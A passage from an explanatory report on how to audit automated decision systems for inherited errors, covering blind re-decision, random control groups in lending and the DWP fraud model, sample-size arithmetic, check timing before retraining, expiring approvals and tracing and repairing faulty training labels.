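| New York hiring tools | One vendor reused applicants' game results for up to 330 days | Yearly auditors | Other groups' selection rates | Gaps between groups, with no duty to correct them |
| Michigan fraud findings | Penalties followed, often with no staff involved | Agency staff under federal oversight | Evidence of intent, without wage averaging | About 44,000 findings reversed |

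The IBM and Michigan reviewers made the most direct repairs, and both groups used a standard that the system's past outputs had not shaped. Eight cases are too few to prove that the standard was the reason, and both groups also had an unusually clear fault to work with. But the visa managers reviewed their tool far more often than either group and learned much less about its errors.

### Deciding the case again without seeing the answer

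Blind re-decision is one way to get an independent standard. Someone removes the tool's output from the file, along with the first decision and any notes that staff wrote after seeing either. A second official then decides the case from the original evidence, such as the hospital's letter rather than a summary of it. Reviewers compare the two decisions only after the second has been made.

A disagreement with the tool does not prove that the tool was wrong, because people also disagree with each other. Suppose two officials separately re-decide 500 cases. They disagree with each other on 40, and each disagrees with the tool on 60. Much of the disagreement with the tool could then be ordinary variation in judgement. The direction of the disagreements helps to distinguish tool error from this variation. If 50 of the 60 are cases that the tool refused and the official would have approved, the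 tool probably errs towards refusal. A third person can settle the disputed cases, again without knowing which answer came from the tool.

The method fails if the evidence is gone, as it was for a fifth of the visa decisions that inspectors sampled, or if the new official shares the old mistake. For *AI Impermanence* (2025), Brecker, Lins and colleagues interviewed 26 people who build, assess or study AI systems. Interviewees warned that a reviewer may find nothing suspicious in a biased decision because it matches past decisions. The researchers suggest using outside assessors, who are less likely to regard those decisions as normal.

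Even the original evidence can mislead a reviewer who does not know how it came about. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1990s model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, to help decide whom to admit to hospital. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The records accurately showed that fewer of these patients had died, but this was because hospitals had admitted them at once and watched them closely. Checking each death against the file would have confirmed the data. Doctors recognised the problem when they saw the rule the model had learned.

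A useful principle from the aerospace industry is to test for a fault at the level where it arises. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reports that aerospace audits of how components work together also require independent auditors and a traceable process. If an error arises because one office's output becomes another's evidence, reviewers have to follow cases through both offices. AI auditors have little practice at this. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents on such audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed proposed a method rather than applying an existing one.

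### Lending to people at random

Blind re-decision can show that a refusal was unreasonable, but not whether the applicant would have repaid. Testing a model only on accepted borrowers, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls the "known good-bad" approach, also leaves this unknown. In a random comparison group, chance rather than the model decides who gets a loan, so reviewers can see whether some applicants the model would have refused repay.

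The lender Monedo approved 1,967 loans in this way. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 66% of them turned out bad, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans that Monedo had accepted normally. The random loans also make it possible to estimate roughly how many good borrowers Monedo refused, which a review of the accepted loans alone could not do. Monedo usually accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If the two sets of applicants were otherwise comparable, between about 16% and 27% of the people it refused would have repaid.

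Collecting this information left Monedo with about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normal approvals would have produced. Borrowers who defaulted may also have ended up with debts and damaged credit records. A lender can limit the harm by keeping the loans small, or by giving applicants just below the threshold a higher chance of approval than those far below it. If it records each applicant's chance of approval, it can weight the results to represent everyone who had some chance.

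How acceptable a random decision is depends on what is being decided. Approving a few extra applicants or giving some low-risk patients an extra test usually does limited harm. Refusing qualified applicants at random is harder to justify, and withholding a treatment known to work is unacceptable. When a treatment is scarce and doctors do not know which of two patients would benefit more, a lottery may be as fair as any other method. Avoiding randomness altogether also harms the people whom the system wrongly refuses, and nobody counts their losses.

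Some hidden outcomes already exist, so a reviewer can recover them without changing how anyone is treated. For example, a hospital might trace patients who went elsewhere for later care. Mansouri tested ways to choose which outcomes to recover, using loans whose repayment was known but temporarily hidden from the analysis. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes at random removed 16% of the uncertainty about a model's largest errors. Choosing the cases where the outcome was least certain and mattered most to the measured error removed a median of 61%. This targeted method relies on an assumption about how hidden cases may differ from observed ones, so a reviewer still needs some random cases to check it.

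### The DWP's checks on benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) combines a random control group with partly blind review. Since 2021, it has used a machine learning model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. Advances help new claimants pay bills before their first regular payment. According to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in the government's register of algorithms, the model refers high-risk requests to staff, mixed with requests from the control group. Staff do not see a risk score and are not told that the model sent the case.

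This design is much better than the visa tool's coloured ratings because staff cannot simply agree with a score, and the control group shows what they would find without the model. DWP reports that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. That ratio does not measure how often the model is wrong. If staff rejected 5% of the control group and 15% of the flagged requests, 85 of every 100 flagged requests would still be sound.

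Checking a sound request usually delays it only briefly. DWP's yearly fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports a median delay of one day for flagged requests that staff later approved. A random check would probably cause a similar delay. This is minor compared with a refusal, but a day can matter to someone who needs the advance to pay a bill.

The assessment also found a fault in the model, which flagged some older claimants more often than those aged 35 to 44, even though staff were less likely to reject the older claimants it flagged. It also flagged foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff rejected the same share of both groups' flagged requests. DWP decided to retrain the model and repeat the analysis.

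However, the assessment counted a referral as correct if staff rejected the request, so a mistake by staff would count as a success for the model. It also compared groups' outcomes only among requests the model had flagged, so it could not show how much fraud the model missed in each group. A large enough control group could reveal this. Too few flagged claimants had answered questions about characteristics such as ethnicity for DWP to test for bias on those grounds. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's objection that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

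Trendall also reports that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests, and that DWP did not say whether the savings exceeded the model's cost. A review should compare the two, because there is no point in fixing the errors of a model that isn't worth running.

Outsiders can check little of this, since DWP withheld 17 fields of the register entry to avoid helping fraudsters. But the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, saw classified information. In August 2026, the IMA announced in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was satisfied with the safeguards and that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. Such confidential access is a sensible compromise. However, other features can act as proxies for nationality even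 when a model leaves it out, so the higher referral rate still needs an explanation.

The control group may soon matter more. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing AI to choose which existing claims staff review. If staff reviewed only those claims, DWP would learn about errors only where the AI had already predicted them.

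### How many cases to check

A review can use the right standard and still miss an error because it examines too few cases. Let p be the share of decisions that are wrong. Each randomly chosen case is sound with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n cases contain no error is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A reviewer needs to check enough cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The last column is for a reviewer who recognises only half of the errors, though someone who has worked with the tool for months may recognise even fewer.

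| Share of decisions that are wrong | Cases needed | Cases needed if the reviewer misses half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

These numbers barely depend on the size of the archive, so 299 cases are about as informative for a million decisions as for 20,000. A sample without errors doesn't show that all the decisions are right. If 2% of them are wrong, a sample of 59 has a 30% chance of containing no error. Measuring the error rate takes more cases than detecting an error. If the rate is around 5%, estimating it to within two percentage points takes about 460 cases.

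A review needs a separate sample to find errors that affect a small group. Suppose 2% of applicants live in one district, and a faulty rule makes half of the decisions about them wrong. A random sample of 299 would include about six people from the district and perhaps three of the errors. A reviewer could easily treat those three as unrelated mistakes. Drawing extra cases from every district would make the pattern visible, even if nobody suspected that district in advance.

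Sampling only refusals or complaints, where reviewers expect to find more errors, is a poor way to judge a system, though it is an efficient way to find people to help. An office that checked only refusals could get a perfect result by approving everyone, even if some approvals were wrong. Complaints, like requests for review, leave out errors that the people affected cannot see.

A better method is to sample both refusals and approvals and weight the results. Suppose an office refused 150 applications and approved 850. Reviewers check 100 of each and find 33 wrongful refusals and 2 wrongful approvals. Each refusal in the sample represents 1.5 refusals, and each approval represents 8.5, so the office made about 50 wrongful refusals and 17 wrongful approvals. That is an error rate of 6.7%, compared with 17.5% in the unweighted sample. The estimate for approvals is very uncertain because it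 rests on two cases, so the office should check more approvals before relying on the estimate.

### Checking outputs before anyone reuses them

The best time for a check depends on how quickly outputs become the basis for something else. Suppose an office decides 1,000 applications a month and retrains its tool at the end of each month on that month's decisions. In January, a fault starts causing 50 wrongful refusals a month. The office can re-decide 300 cases a year. It could re-decide all 300 in December, or 25 each month before retraining.

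| | 300 cases in December | 25 cases every month |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding an error before the first retraining | 0% | 72% |
| Chance of finding one before the third retraining | 0% | 98% |
| Wrongful refusals before anyone finds an error | 600 | About 70 on average |
| Retrainings on faulty data before the December check | 11 | Usually none or one |

The December review is almost certain to find the fault, but by then the office has trained 11 new versions on faulty decisions. Monthly checks take the same amount of work and usually find the fault before it has spread. They help only if the office keeps each month's decisions out of the training data until the check is done, and investigates further after even one error, although one error in 25 cases may look too minor to delay retraining.

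Under the same principle, different systems need checks at different intervals. The Home Office could have checked a sample of refusals before each quarterly update of its risk data. An agent's new rule needs checking before the software stores it in memory, which may be minutes after the task. Caetano and colleagues point out that a faulty automated system can affect an organisation's entire customer base at once, whereas one employee's mistakes reach fewer people. They also note that organisations often check human decisions late and in small samples, which is riskier when a machine makes the decisions.

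A new model, a new source of data or several complaints from one place should prompt a check, even if none is scheduled. DWP, for example, retrains its model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. An unexpected improvement deserves attention too, since a hospital model can appear more accurate because its predictions have changed patients' treatment. But an inherited error may cause none of these events, so scheduled checks are still needed.

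When a system learns continuously, there may not be enough time to assess its outputs between learning cycles, and assessors often have to re-examine the whole system after each one, according to people interviewed by Brecker and colleagues. Many organisations avoid continuous learning for this reason. *Manage*, guidance now under revision from the US standards agency NIST, recommends planning resources to manage the risks of systems that update themselves or whose training data lack ground truth.

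If reviewers cannot keep up, the simplest solution is to retrain less often, but the model then becomes less accurate when the world changes. The grocery delivery company Instacart used a model to suggest replacement products, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% in March 2020 as the pandemic changed how people shopped. An office facing such a change could retrain early on a small set of recent cases that people decided without the tool, and add the other recent cases once someone has checked them.

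### Approvals that expire

A scheduled review is easy to postpone when the system keeps running regardless. If approval expires, the organisation has to stop using the system unless someone renews the approval in time. Under such a rule, Los Angeles could not have used PredPol for seven years before its first official review. The organisation would also have a reason to keep the records and staff that a renewal requires.

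Expiry dates already exist in some areas. For example, certificates under the EU's data protection law last up to three years. Brecker and colleagues argue against giving every AI system the same fixed period, because a change in a system's surroundings can make an assessment out of date even if the model stays the same. Their objection is a good reason to vary the period and to let major changes end an approval early, but it does not justify removing the end date, because the longer a system runs, the more chances there are for an unnoticed change.

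Renewal also has to depend on new evidence. An organisation should have to submit results from a recent blind re-decision or random comparison group, not just resubmit last year's questionnaire.

Stopping a system abruptly can also do harm. If the approval for a hospital's sepsis warnings lapsed because an auditor was late, patients could die. Such systems need either a tested fallback or a short extension, with a published reason and a limit on the number of extensions.

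### Tracing and removing an error

An error stays in the models and files that depend on it even after a review finds it. Suppose version 1 of a tool wrongly refuses people, and an office uses version 1's decisions to train version 2, and version 2's to train version 3. Correcting version 1 would not help current applicants, because version 3 now decides their cases, and the earlier refusals would stay on people's files if the office corrected only version 3's training data.

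A provenance record lets staff find every model and decision that may have inherited an error. For each decision, it should show which version of the tool was involved, what evidence the official saw, and whether the official decided before or after seeing the output. For each model, it should list the data sets used in training. Where nobody kept such records, dates may still help, because labels from before the tool's introduction cannot contain its errors, although they may contain older human ones.

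The most reliable repair is to train a new model on a data set from before the error. This requires a dated copy that nobody has overwritten. Training the current model further on corrected examples takes less computing, but may leave part of what it learned from the faulty ones. The older data set also misses later changes. The office can reduce this problem by keeping the recent applications and replacing their labels with new decisions from reviewers who cannot see the original ones.

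Retraining a large language model from scratch can be extremely expensive. GPT-5.5 had already begun training when OpenAI found the cause of the goblins, and OpenAI used an instruction to suppress them in its coding tool. Such an instruction leaves the underlying fault in place, which was a proportionate response to a verbal habit but would be much less acceptable for a model that decided who received a benefit.

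Regulators can also order a company to delete a model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos without proper consent. In 2023, the FTC settled with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. The settlement required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms developed from them, and banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

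These orders responded to unlawful or unfair practices rather than to inherited error as such, but deletion suits both. It prevents a company from keeping the benefit of bad data and stops a faulty model from producing more labels. But it does not correct a decision that someone else has already copied into another file, and it can destroy the evidence needed to find the people affected. A regulator could therefore require the company to stop using the model at once but keep a sealed copy, along with the decision records, until reviewers have traced its effects.

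The last step is to reopen past decisions. If the fault lies in a rule, as with wage averaging in Michigan, the organisation can identify everyone the rule affected and should reopen their cases without waiting for them to apply. If the fault is less specific, it can start with a random sample and extend the review to groups where errors are common. The most urgent cases are those where the old decision is still causing harm, such as a debt the state is still collecting.

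### When a decision should stay final

There are good reasons not to reopen every past decision. People make plans based on official decisions, and someone who received a visa five years ago may now have a job and a family in the country. Evidence also disappears over time, so a later decision is not necessarily better. Reviewing old cases leaves less time for new ones, and disputes stay unsettled if anyone can challenge a decision indefinitely. For these reasons, legal systems set time limits on appeals.

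The argument for a time limit is weaker when the organisation caused the mistake and the affected person could not have known about it. A one-year limit makes little sense for an applicant who learns after three years that a faulty tool rated them high-risk. It would be fairer to start the period when the person could reasonably have discovered the error. In Michigan, enforcing a one-year limit would have left many unsupported fraud findings in place.

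Finality also protects people more than it protects institutions. An office can correct a wrongful refusal without upsetting anyone's plans, unless someone else received the job or the last available place. But withdrawing a benefit or visa granted by mistake can seriously harm a person who relied on it in good faith. Reviewers should therefore be more willing to reopen a decision when the correction would help the person than when it would harm them, unless the person obtained the decision by fraud.

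An office can leave a decision final and still stop using it as a training label. If it discovers that it approved someone by mistake, it can let the approval stand but mark the case as unsound in the training data. It can do the same with a refusal that is too old to reopen. The next model is then not trained on the mistake, even where the law or fairness prevents the office from changing the outcome.
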